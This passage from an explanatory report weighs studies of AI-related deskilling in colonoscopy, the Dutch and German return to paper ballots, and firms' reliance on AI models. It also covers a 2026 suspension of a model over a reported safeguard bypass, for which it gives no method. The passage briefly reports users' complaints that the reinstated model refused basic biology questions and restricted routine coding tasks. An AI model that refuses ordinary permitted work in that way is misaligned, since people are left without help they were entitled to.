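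Loss of skill is only one of the remaining explanations. All four centres introduced AI, so none could show what would have happened without it, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing in more than a third of cases.

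The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because an unusually good three months tends to come before a more ordinary three months, whatever happens in between.

The AI days give another reason for doubt. With AI on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the old rate, although that difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points on average, so if doctors had only become worse at searching alone, the AI days should probably have matched or beaten the old rate. The patients or the workload may therefore have changed, but the results also fit Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

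Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the study as a way of generating hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

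### When the AI went away

Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who already found many adenomas got better even in the rooms without AI, and weaker doctors stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved over three years for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

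*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a critique of the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI, and suggests that the AI drew doctors' attention to trivial growths. The Japanese study did not assign patients at random, so more of the seriously ill patients may have ended up in the rooms without AI. If the critique is right, though, the problem occurs while doctors are using the AI, and switching it off would help.

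The Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is the most useful for judging whether doctors can go back to working without AI, because it measured their performance after the AI was removed. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

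| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 53 | 13 |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| When doctors worked without AI | on some days, while using it on others | in some rooms, while others had it | before using it and after its removal |
| Detection without AI | fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | did not decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI had gone were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, below that range. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, at least in the Norwegian clinics and by this slightly different measure, but a smaller loss is possible.

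Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two findings. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas in Norway any bad habits may have faded once the AI had gone for good. If they faded quickly, the trial's results would look much the same as if there had been no loss at all. The six experienced Norwegians did about 174 colonoscopies each after the removal. If their detection rate had been 6 points lower for the first 30 and then recovered completely, the average for the whole phase would have fallen by 6 × 30 ÷ 174 ≈ 1 point. That is about the difference the trial found, and it is much too small to distinguish from chance.

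A hospital whose AI suddenly fails is more like the Polish clinics, because its doctors were using the AI until it failed. If the Polish drop is real, patients would be most at risk at the start of an outage, when staff must also find the paper forms.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are. Only one of the studies it appraised, the Polish one, examined doctors' unaided skill after using AI. The Norwegian trial is another reason to be cautious about claims of permanent damage.

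### Trainees who never learn

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already has, from "never-skilling", a term it credits to Berzin and Topol. Never-skilling describes trainees who have always worked with AI and so might never learn the skill. A hospital can respond to deskilling by letting its doctors practise, since experts may recover what they have lost. Never-skilled doctors would have to be taught by someone who learned before the AI arrived, which will become harder to arrange as those people retire.

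None of the three colonoscopy studies tests this. The Polish doctors were all experts, although the editorial on the Japanese study mistakenly says that the fall was greatest among less experienced ones. The Japanese study left out novices. The seven "inexperienced" Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had already learned the basics. AI raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%, and the rate fell to 36.3% after the AI was removed. Once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, that final rate was almost no higher than the rate before AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes this part of the trial much less certain.

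*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an October 2026 review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, confirmed that AI helps these doctors find adenomas while it is on. The review's priority question for research was how using AI affects their later performance without it.

Some evidence from surgery is encouraging. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching wounds in kidneys in a laboratory while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than the comparison group even in sessions without the guidance. This may be because the trainees still had to make the movements themselves, whereas an AI that marks polyps does the searching for the doctor. But stitching in a laboratory is very different from operating on patients.

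### Time with the AI off

In a letter to the journal about the Polish study, published under the same title, a group of doctors (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) recommended preserving unaided skill through scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. They also argued that some loss of practice is acceptable if doctors put the time to better use, such as inspecting more of the bowel, and the hospital preserves the skills it would need when the AI is absent or wrong.

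Checking both rates separately seems clearly worthwhile, since a hospital that records only the combined rate would not notice a decline until the AI failed. The case for AI-off periods is less clear. The Polish doctors already did 47% of their later colonoscopies without AI (648 of 1,382), so if AI did harm their skill, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent that. The Japanese doctors also had some rooms with AI and some without, and their skill did not decline.

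How doctors practise without AI may matter more than how much they do it. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal, cited an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. They took this to mean that doctors were waiting for the marker instead of searching. A doctor who keeps that habit on AI-off days gets little useful practice, like a pilot who flies a beacon approach by following the GPS map. Levartovsky and Kopylov wanted trainees to have AI-off sessions combined with structured tests and teaching on the growths that are hardest to see.

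Turning AI off so that doctors can practice without it can harm patients. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by eight percentage points, turning it off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies would leave about eight more people with undetected adenomas. In Norway the AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors, so practicing without it would have done their patients little harm. Simulators would avoid the problem if practice on recorded videos carries over to real examinations.

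Even if every doctor keeps the skill, a hospital may have too few doctors to work without the AI. Sánchez describes a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found by screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. If a screening programme reduced its staff by the same share, returning to the old method would take about 1.8 times the reading time its remaining staff could provide (1 ÷ 0.56), and new radiologists take years to train.

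## Elections that went back to paper

The Netherlands replaced nearly all of its manual voting with machines, then went back to paper and pencil across the whole country, which is an unusually complete reversal. It helped that almost anyone can learn to count ballots in a few minutes, whereas a radiologist takes years to train. Germany stopped using the same make of machine, and Ireland scrapped thousands of them after only a small trial. None of the machines used AI, only ordinary programs that stored votes and added them up.

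### Push-button voting

The Dutch government began promoting electronic voting machines in 1994, according to Jacobs and Pieters's *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*. The Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007) reports that 97.7% of municipalities used machines by March 2006. Most of the machines came from the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed a button for their candidate, the machine stored the choice in memory, and officials printed the totals at the end of the day.

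Municipalities liked the quick results and needed fewer polling stations. Hardly anyone asked how to check the count. The official 1997 requirements covered power cuts and faulty components but did not mention recounts. The machines kept no paper record of each vote, so officials who wanted a recount could only print the same totals again. The railway signallers at Machynlleth had a similar problem when their screen shared a fault with the computer they were checking.

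### A voting machine that played chess

In the summer of 2006, Rop Gonggrijp and other computer experts started a campaign called "We don't trust voting computers". They obtained some Nedap machines and worked out how the software operated. Gonggrijp, Hengeveld and colleagues (2006) reported that anyone with brief access to a machine before an election could take control of its results almost undetectably. To show that the machines were ordinary computers, the campaigners adapted one to play chess. They could also tell how someone was voting by picking up a machine's radio emissions from several metres away.

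A national television programme broadcast the findings on 4 October, seven weeks before a general election. The demonstrations showed that someone could rig an election but gave no evidence that anyone had. The minister responsible had the program chips replaced and the machines sealed, and asked the intelligence service to look into the radio emissions. The service found a worse problem in touch-screen machines from another supplier, Sdu, whose emissions might allow someone outside the polling station to reconstruct the whole screen.

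Three weeks before the vote, the minister suspended the Sdu machines. The suspension affected about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam. Some districts received spare Nedap machines and others used paper. Amsterdam had introduced voting machines only that spring, according to NDI's *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*. Many of its poll workers had therefore probably run a paper election before.

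### Back to the red pencil

The government set up two inquiries. The first published *Stemmachines, een verweesd dossier* ("Voting machines, an orphaned file") in April 2007. According to Jacobs and Pieters, its main criticism was that the government had too little expertise and depended too much on outside companies. Jacobs was a member of the second inquiry, the Election Process Advisory Commission, which reported that September. It preferred paper ballots because people could understand and check them, but did not want them counted by hand. It proposed that voters print a paper ballot, check it and put it in a box, and that a scanner then count the ballots. The hardware would cost about €61 million, not including custom software and protection against radio emissions.

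A court in Alkmaar decertified the Nedap voting machines on 1 October 2007, according to EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007), and later that month the Dutch government withdrew the regulation that allowed voting machines. The Register (2007) reported that people in Utrecht would vote for a mayor the following week in the traditional way.

The proposed replacement proved impractical. A prototype printer with enough shielding weighed almost 100 kilograms, and officials would have had to test thousands of printers individually. In May 2008 the government decided to stay with paper. It still hoped to try electronic counting, but parliament was not convinced. In the European election of June 2009, every Dutch municipality voted and counted by hand for the first time in years, according to *Elke stem telt* ("Every vote counts"), a later government commission's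 2013 report.

A Nedap machine cost a municipality about €5,000, so one for each of the country's 9,000 or so polling stations would have cost about €45 million. The machines had probably lost most of that value by 2008, and the supplier agreed to take them back for disposal. Ballot boxes, booths and printed ballots were fairly cheap, and the lasting expense was the extra staff.

Dutch voters still use paper ballots, and poll workers still count them by hand in public. Software then adds up the results and allocates the seats. Using this software has been compulsory since August 2025, according to the Electoral Council (Kiesraad, 2025). The council is developing a replacement called Abacus, which government IT reviewers wanted ready for the March 2027 elections.

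The Netherlands has therefore kept software for adding up the votes, the part of the job that outsiders can most easily check. Municipalities publish the figures from each polling station, so anyone can add them up again. After the March 2026 municipal elections, residents of Zoetermeer had until 8:30 am on 24 March to report errors (Municipality of Zoetermeer's *Official reports on the vote counts for the 2026 municipal council election*). But in February 2017 the home affairs minister announced that votes in that year's general election would be counted entirely by hand because someone might hack the software (DutchNews.nl's *Dutch election votes to be counted by hand due to computer hacking* (2017)).

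### What a German voter must be able to check

About two million Germans used Nedap voting machines in the 2005 federal election. Two people challenged this, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that using the machines had been unconstitutional.

The court reasoned that because voters hand power to parliament through an election, they must be able to satisfy themselves that the transfer is lawful. Even when officials run the election properly, citizens must be able to check its essential steps, from the casting of votes to the result, "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

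The Nedap machines failed this test. A display showed voters that the machine had registered their vote, but they could not see what it had stored. Officials could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, but this would not reveal a vote moved from one party to another. The court also thought that errors or fraud could do more damage with the machines than with paper, because one faulty or altered program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying a paper election takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

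The interior ministry argued that its safeguards made manipulation no more likely than in a paper election. The court replied that official testing, seals and secure storage could not replace checks by citizens. Publishing the source code could not replace them either, because only specialists can assess it. The court also held that speed did not justify an exception, because the constitution does not require a result soon after the polls close, and German officials could usually produce a provisional one within hours without machines.

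But the court upheld the law that permits voting machines. It struck down the regulation governing their approval and use because the regulation did not ensure that people could check the vote. Acceptable systems could include machines that also printed a record for the voter to inspect, and scanners or digital pens that recorded votes marked on paper. The court left open whether a technology without paper could qualify. It also let the 2005 result stand, because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been tampered with.

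This made human legibility a strict legal requirement, because ordinary citizens as well as trained staff have to be able to understand the process. By the same reasoning, publishing the code and test results of an AI that counted votes would not be enough, but an AI that read paper ballots might be acceptable because people could recount them. The argument depends on the special role of elections, so it would not automatically apply to a hospital or a power grid. It also protects people's ability to check a result, which is different from keeping enough staff to run the whole process by hand.

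### Ireland's unused machines

Ireland tried Nedap voting machines in three constituencies in 2002 and then bought 7,500 for the whole country. Bertie Ahern, then prime minister, warned in 2006 that Ireland would be a laughing stock "with our stupid oul pencils", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pencils, not pixels*. That July, an official commission recommended against using the system until its hardware and software were changed.

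The government considered modifying the machines, adding a paper record, or referring the question to an electoral commission, but in April 2009 it ended the project. By then the project had cost about €54.4 million, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Termination of Major ICT Projects*.

Like the £29 million spent on Exhibition Road, this money was gone whatever the government decided. If finishing the project had cost another €20 million and brought benefits worth €10 million, it would have lost a further €10 million, whether the state had already spent €5 million or €54 million. The Comptroller and Auditor General judged that it is correct to abandon a project that is not working, because this avoids more wasted spending.

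Putting off the decision added to storage costs. Local officials had rented space for the machines, in one case on a lease running until 2029, and storage cost €140,000 a year towards the end, The Journal reported. A recycling company eventually paid €70,267 for all the machines (The Irish Times' *Controversial €55m e-voting machines to be scrapped*), or about €9 each, compared with a purchase price of roughly €5,500 each.

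Ireland is weak evidence about going back to paper, because almost none of its voters had stopped using it. It does show the advantage of testing a new system before dismantling the old one, since Ireland lost a lot of money on the new system but its elections carried on as normal.

### Mistakes made by hand

The Dutch return to paper has had critics from the start. *Voting with confidence* called manual counting "error-prone", and *Elke stem telt* found that poll workers made mistakes, voters sometimes spoiled their ballots by accident, and results came late. Many people with disabilities could not vote on paper without help, though eleven municipalities had offered voting machines with audio in 2006.

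Paper elections are also hard on staff. Bijleveld-Schouten (2009), the minister who oversaw the return to paper, acknowledged that it lengthened poll workers' day, and municipalities said that many were no longer available. The association of municipal registry staff has called the paper process unworkable and wants fully digital elections, according to Gemeente.nu. Members of the Dutch Senate cited a 79% rise in municipalities' election costs over eleven years, after adjusting for inflation (Eerste Kamer). That figure covers all election costs, so it does not show how much hand counting adds.

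Hand-counting errors are less likely than a software fault to favour the same party everywhere. Suppose poll workers at each of 9,000 polling stations miscount a party's votes by two, too high as often as too low. Most of the errors cancel out, leaving a typical national error of 2 × √9,000, or about 190 votes. A faulty program that took two votes from the party at every station would take 18,000 in total. In 2006 a seat in parliament represented about 66,000 votes, so the software error would be far more likely to change the result. Human errors do not always cancel out, since poll workers could all misread a confusing form in the same way, but officials can still recount the ballots.

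Scanners could keep this advantage if officials checked them against the paper. *Elke stem telt* recommended electronic counting with random checks. If 5% of scanners miscounted, hand counts at 60 randomly chosen polling stations would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those scanners (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 0.5% miscounted, the chance would fall to about 26%, so a close election would need a larger sample.

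The case for paper ballots is therefore stronger than the case for counting them all by hand. Both Dutch commissions that looked for a new voting method wanted machines to count the ballots. But hand counting gives thousands of people regular practice at what they would need to do if scanners failed.

### Why the Dutch could go back

The Netherlands holds about one election a year, so officials could change the system between elections. About 20 months passed between the withdrawal of the regulation and the European election of June 2009. Some districts made the change in three weeks in 2006, but they were a small part of the country.

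Counting is also easy to divide up and to teach. The 9.85 million votes cast in 2006 would average about 1,100 per polling station. When Zoetermeer recruited people to count candidates' votes in March 2026, anyone aged 18 or over could apply, and counters would get their instructions on arrival (Municipality of Zoetermeer's *Information for counters on March 19*).

Paper voting had never disappeared, either. A few municipalities had kept it, and Dutch citizens abroad could vote by post. The national government could withdraw approval for every machine, even though most municipalities wanted to keep theirs. Unlike Swedish drivers in 1967, polling stations could switch at different times, because a paper vote in Utrecht counts the same even if Rotterdam still uses machines.

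A hospital ward or a power grid runs continuously, so it has no gap like the one between elections in which to change methods. Its staff cannot finish hours late, as vote counters can, and much of their work takes years to learn. Services also differ in whether the old method is still used nearby and whether one authority can order a return to it. Ireland's health service had a single national body in charge and some departments still on paper, but a logistics network shared by hundreds of firms may have neither.

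But a continuous service can practise far more often than once a year. If its parts can run separately, it can also switch one ward or substation to manual working while the others carry on.

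## Organisations that run on AI models

A Dutch municipality could go back to paper ballots because almost anyone can learn to count them. An office that hands its work to AI may find it harder to go back, even if its physical setup hasn't changed. Experienced people leave, and the office begins to keep records and set deadlines on the assumption that a machine will do the work.

The cases in this section involve advanced AI in everyday commercial use, so their lessons apply more directly to AI-coordinated infrastructure than those from railways or voting machines. But there are few such cases, and the best-known interruption so far was short.

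### How a helpful tool becomes a staffing plan

Around three quarters of British financial firms were using AI in November 2024, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that Shelby cites. Most uses involved some automated decision-making, but very few ran entirely by themselves. Those figures are two years old and probably understate what firms do now.

An organisation can come to depend on AI models gradually, as in the hypothetical case of an insurer that receives 600 claims a day. An assessor there can decide 10 claims a day alone, or 15 with an AI model that summarises the files. At first the insurer has 40 assessors, who use the summaries and make every decision. Later it lets the model settle 450 simple claims a day on its own, which leaves 150 for people. Ten assessors using the summaries can handle those, so the insurer stops replacing people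 who leave until only ten remain.

| What the insurer has done | Assessors | Claims decided per day with AI | Claims decided per day if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summarises the files | 40 | 600 | 400 |
| AI also settles simple claims | 40 | 600 | 400 |
| Insurer reduces its staff to match | 10 | 600 | 100 |

After an organisation lets the model work unattended, its staff can still do as much in an emergency as before, at least until they lose practice at simple claims. Staff cuts reduce that capacity, and they may come a year or two later, in a budget with no mention of the model.

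The insurer may also stop writing the notes that a person would need to take over a half-finished claim, and it may promise customers a decision within an hour. Sixty assessors working by hand could decide 600 claims a day, but they would struggle to keep that promise, especially at night.

Managers may not notice how much their organisation has come to rely on AI. Shelby points out that AI often arrives inside a product the firm has bought, or because one team has built it into a workflow, and that nobody adds it to the list of things a service depends on. A tool that began in a minor role can also gradually become part of an important service.

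### Nineteen days without two models

On 9 June 2026 the software platform GitHub began offering Claude Fable 5, a new model from the American company Anthropic, in its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) described the model as designed for long, autonomous coding and office tasks. By 12 June the model was no longer available.

The US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everybody.

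Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the evidence too weak to justify a recall, because the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later added safeguards, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July.

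Formal reversibility therefore worked, since a government was able to cut off customers worldwide from two leading models within hours. It is much less clear whether those customers had practical reversibility.

GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot the same day and kept offering Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8. At a trade fair in Paris the following week, Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said they already used models from several suppliers (Marchandon, in *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). But Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously, and that no alternative was ready (Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*).

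Neither Marchandon nor Birchall names a firm whose work stopped, or one that brought people back to do the work. The alternatives in both articles are other models and suppliers. This is weak evidence because the companies were describing their own preparations in public and had an obvious reason to sound ready.

The clearest complaint was about cybersecurity. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives had warned in an open letter that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused. The letter is evidence that people in the industry were worried, but it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded because of the order.

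The June withdrawal was also an easy test. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, but hardly any of them can have cut staff or rebuilt a process around Fable 5 in three days, and the models they had been using the week before still worked. We would learn far more if a model that firms had relied on for two years were withdrawn, particularly if its older versions were withdrawn too.

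The dispute over the evidence matters for any future order. Officials can stop a model on a suspicion if customers can switch easily, because a mistake would do little harm. But if stopping the model would bring hospitals and banks to a halt, every false alarm would do serious damage, and officials may wait for proof that arrives too late. Good fallbacks therefore make it easier to act on weak evidence of danger, including for people who think the June order was a mistake.

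### Another model or another person

Replacing one AI with another keeps the service going but doesn't bring back human work. Suppose the insurer loses its model and switches to a weaker one, which still summarises files but can settle only 350 claims a day by itself. That leaves 250 a day for the ten assessors, who can decide 150 between them. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 1,900 after 19 days. With no AI, it would grow by 500 a day and reach 9,500.

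Going back to people permanently would require 60 assessors, so the insurer would have to find 50 more. If hiring and training them took 90 days, 45,000 claims would be waiting when they started. The insurer would then need still more people to clear the backlog, or customers would have to wait longer. This helps explain why executives talk about a second supplier.

How much protection a substitute gives depends on what has gone wrong.

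| Substitute | One model withdrawn | Whole supplier unavailable | One country's remote AI services cut off | Firm must stop using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same supplier | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A model from another supplier in the same country | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| An open-weight model on the firm's own servers | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Trained staff, with ordinary software | Works | Works | Works | Works |

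A firm can download an open-weight model and run it itself, so the developer cannot switch it off remotely. Siemens told Marchandon that it uses two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen, alongside American and European ones. The American models at Siemens include Nvidia's Nemotron, which Octave Klaba, head of the French cloud company OVHcloud, overlooked when he called Europe's own open models unimpressive and said that only Chinese ones were left. A European firm can therefore use open-weight models to avoid depending on American services, but it may then rely on a Chinese developer for its next upgrade.

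"Works" in the table also assumes that the firm has tested the substitute on its own files, since an untested model may not be ready when the firm needs it. Renault listed DeepSeek among its models but said it was not yet using it in a meaningful way.

Spreading the work costs money too. Birchall cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of organisations said cost and performance outweighed concerns about sovereignty, meaning control over their own technology. In the same research, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep their AI work in home markets. Keeping work there helps only if they also control the model, since a foreign supplier could still withdraw a service that runs in a British data centre.

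GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) records a smaller interruption two weeks after the model's return. On 16 July, Copilot users got errors from Fable 5 for about four and a half hours. The error rate averaged 1.4% and peaked at 30.85%. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model, or a setting that chose one for them. A second model is clearly the right fallback for this kind of fault, and it would not make sense to recall staff for an afternoon.

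### A service that runs and gives wrong answers

A change in a model's behaviour can be harder to notice than a failure that produces an error message. In the days after Fable 5 came back, some users reported that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before. Anthropic said that an Opus model would handle some routine coding work. A firm that switched Fable 5 back on may therefore have received a somewhat different tool under the same name.

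Shelby calls the more dangerous version of this "silent degradation". The model keeps answering promptly and in the right format, but more of its answers are wrong. Its supplier may have changed it, or the cases it receives may have changed. Monitoring that only checks whether the system responds will show no fault.

Shelby's example is a model that scores applications for credit while the lender moves into a new group of customers. Some invented figures make the problem plainer. Suppose the model misjudges 2% of the old customers and 12% of the new ones. If a share s of applicants is new, the overall error rate is

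2% × (1 − s) + 12% × s

The rate is 2% when no applicants are new customers, 4% when a fifth are, and 6% when two-fifths are. The service is available 100% of the time in all three cases.

Shelby wants firms to decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed and start the fallback. If this lender set the limit at 4%, it would have to act when a fifth of its applicants were new. But it might not know it had reached the limit, because a loan can take a year or more to go bad.

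One of Shelby's remedies is to test the model regularly on cases with known answers. If all the test cases came from old customers, the model would keep scoring 98% and the lender would not notice a problem. Such a test is better at catching changes the supplier makes to the model. To catch changes in its customers, the lender also has to watch who is applying, as Shelby recommends, and add new kinds of cases to the test. Shelby concedes that monitoring is considerably harder when an outside company runs the model and can change it without notice.

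This affects human fallbacks as well. In the San Francisco blackout, anyone could see that the robotaxis had stopped. The lender's staff could be trained and ready to take over, yet wait months because nobody had told them the model was failing.

### Which dependencies matter most

Much AI regulation and many voluntary AI standards address whether a system is trustworthy, meaning safe, fair, accurate and properly documented. Shelby argues that a model can meet all of those standards and still leave a firm helpless if it becomes unavailable. A model-risk or ethics committee usually approves the model while another team plans for disruption, and Shelby says they rarely share a register.

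Under the proposed remedy, a firm first lists every AI component behind each important service. It then judges how critical each component is and how the firm would manage without it. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual process or simpler software. If neither is possible, it is "irreducible". Shelby combines these judgements into four tiers.

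| Tier | How critical | How replaceable | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it and watch for wider use |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

One of Shelby's examples is a bank that checks payments for signs of crime. It used to do this with a rules engine, ordinary software that flags a payment if it meets fixed conditions. The bank has replaced the engine with a machine-learning model and scrapped the old rules. Payments are an important service and the bank has no other way to check them, so the model belongs in Tier 1. If the model drifts, it may let suspicious payments through or block legitimate ones without causing an outage. Shelby suggests that the bank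 could maintain a set of rules as a fallback, which would move the model to Tier 2.

The rules alone might not be enough. Suppose the bank handles 2 million payments a day, the model flags 0.1% of them, and a person needs five minutes to review each flag. The bank then needs 21 people on eight-hour shifts to review 2,000 payments a day. If the cruder rules flag 0.5%, it needs about 104 people to review 10,000. A bank that had kept the software but only 21 reviewers would have to delay thousands of payments a day or loosen the rules and miss more crime. It could accept either as a degraded mode, but it should choose which before the model fails.

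Shelby's rule that a fallback doesn't count as a control if it is unstaffed or unpractised applies to the insurer too. The insurer's register might list its model as degradable because "assessors will take over". But the insurer has ten assessors for 600 claims, so Shelby would class the model as irreducible instead and would want the firm to treat the discovery as a serious failing.

Under Shelby's framework, a firm can reach Tier 2 by arranging a second AI supplier, even if none of its employees could do the job. That is reasonable for Shelby's purpose of keeping services running, but a separate test is needed for whether people could take the work back. It would help to divide "substitutable" and "degradable" according to whether the work would pass to another AI, ordinary software or people.

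Shelby's examples are also simplified, and the paper doesn't report any firm trying the method. The rankings depend on judgement, so a manager who wants to avoid the cost of a fallback could call a component less critical than it is. A single firm also can't see how many others rely on the same supplier. If 50 insurers planned to hire temporary assessors from the same agency, each plan might look sound, but most would fail if the insurers all needed assessors at once.

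### What British and European rules require

Financial firms already have to plan for losing a supplier, and the rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. According to Shelby, the main ones stood as follows in July 2026:

- **British operational resilience rules.** Firms must identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption they could accept. They must then show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. The transition period ended in 2025, so the duty is fully in force.
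- **The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.** Since January 2025 it has required financial firms to manage and test their technology, report incidents and control the risks from outside suppliers.
- **The British regime for critical third parties.** The Treasury can place a supplier under direct supervision if its failure would threaten the financial system. Regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. Commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be among those it would designate.
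- **The EU's AI Act.** A provisional agreement of 7 May 2026 postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote.

The FCA has said it does not intend to write special rules for AI. In May 2026 it joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in calling for better plans for recovering from attacks that use AI, but their joint statement added no new requirements. The resilience rules already cover the loss of a model, so a financial firm can't put off planning for it until the AI Act's later deadlines.

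These rules come closer to requiring practical reversibility than the AI laws Perez surveyed, because a bank must keep an important service within its tolerance whatever has failed. However, they let the bank choose how to do this. The guidance for utilities names the kinds of fallback to keep, but it is only advice.

A duration limit also misses silent degradation. A bank could set a tolerance of 24 hours without a payment check, and a model that was still running but had been wrong for six months would never breach it. Shelby's proposal to add accuracy to the tolerance seems well worth adopting, even for firms that ignore the four tiers.

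After June 2026, a regulator could hardly dismiss the sudden loss of a leading model as implausible. A firm that can tolerate only two days of disruption needs a substitute already in place, because it could not choose, test and install one in time after an order that arrives on a Friday evening. Most employers outside finance, including the carmakers and software companies that spoke up in Paris, have no comparable duty.

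### Undoing what agents have done

An insurer can at least check its own claims for mistakes. Returning to human control becomes more complicated when its AI agents, programs that can take actions such as placing orders or moving money, deal directly with agents at other firms.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents to govern such dealings. Some would link an agent to the person or company responsible for it. Others would give agents channels separate from ordinary internet traffic, or let someone monitor an agent and intervene. The proposal closest to reversal is the "rollback", which would cancel or undo an agent's actions, much as a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment.

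Rollbacks work best before anyone has relied on the action. Suppose a faulty agent places an order, and every action prompts three more at other firms within an hour. After four hours there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 further actions to undo, and some perhaps involve lorries that have already left. If each order stayed provisional for an hour, with nobody able to act on it, a person who spotted the mistake within that hour would have only one order to cancel. Every correct order would also be delayed by an hour, which gives firms a reason to shorten the wait as they gain confidence.

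*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) considers markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It distinguishes markets that people design from those that emerge on their own, and "permeable" markets, which exchange money and goods freely with the human economy, from closed ones. Tomasev and colleagues think we are heading towards a vast, permeable market that nobody planned. A fault in it could spread quickly to the human economy, so they want people to design these markets deliberately and control how much passes in and out.

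Complete separation would defeat the purpose for most firms, since a purchasing agent needs to be able to buy real things. A partial barrier, such as a daily spending limit, would contain some of the damage. Separation could also preserve a fallback if people kept trading in a market of their own, because they would stay in practice and keep their contacts, much as Haren's drivers kept an ordinary road beside the shared one.

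Companies have since built some pieces of this. In August 2025 the data-security company Rubrik announced Agent Rewind, a product for undoing changes that agents make to a firm's files and databases. This is useful within one company, which controls its own data, but undoing a deal with another company still requires that company's agreement or a rule that both accepted beforehand. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It uses signed records of what a customer authorised an agent to buy, which should help to settle who is responsible for a bad purchase, but it does not reverse the purchase.

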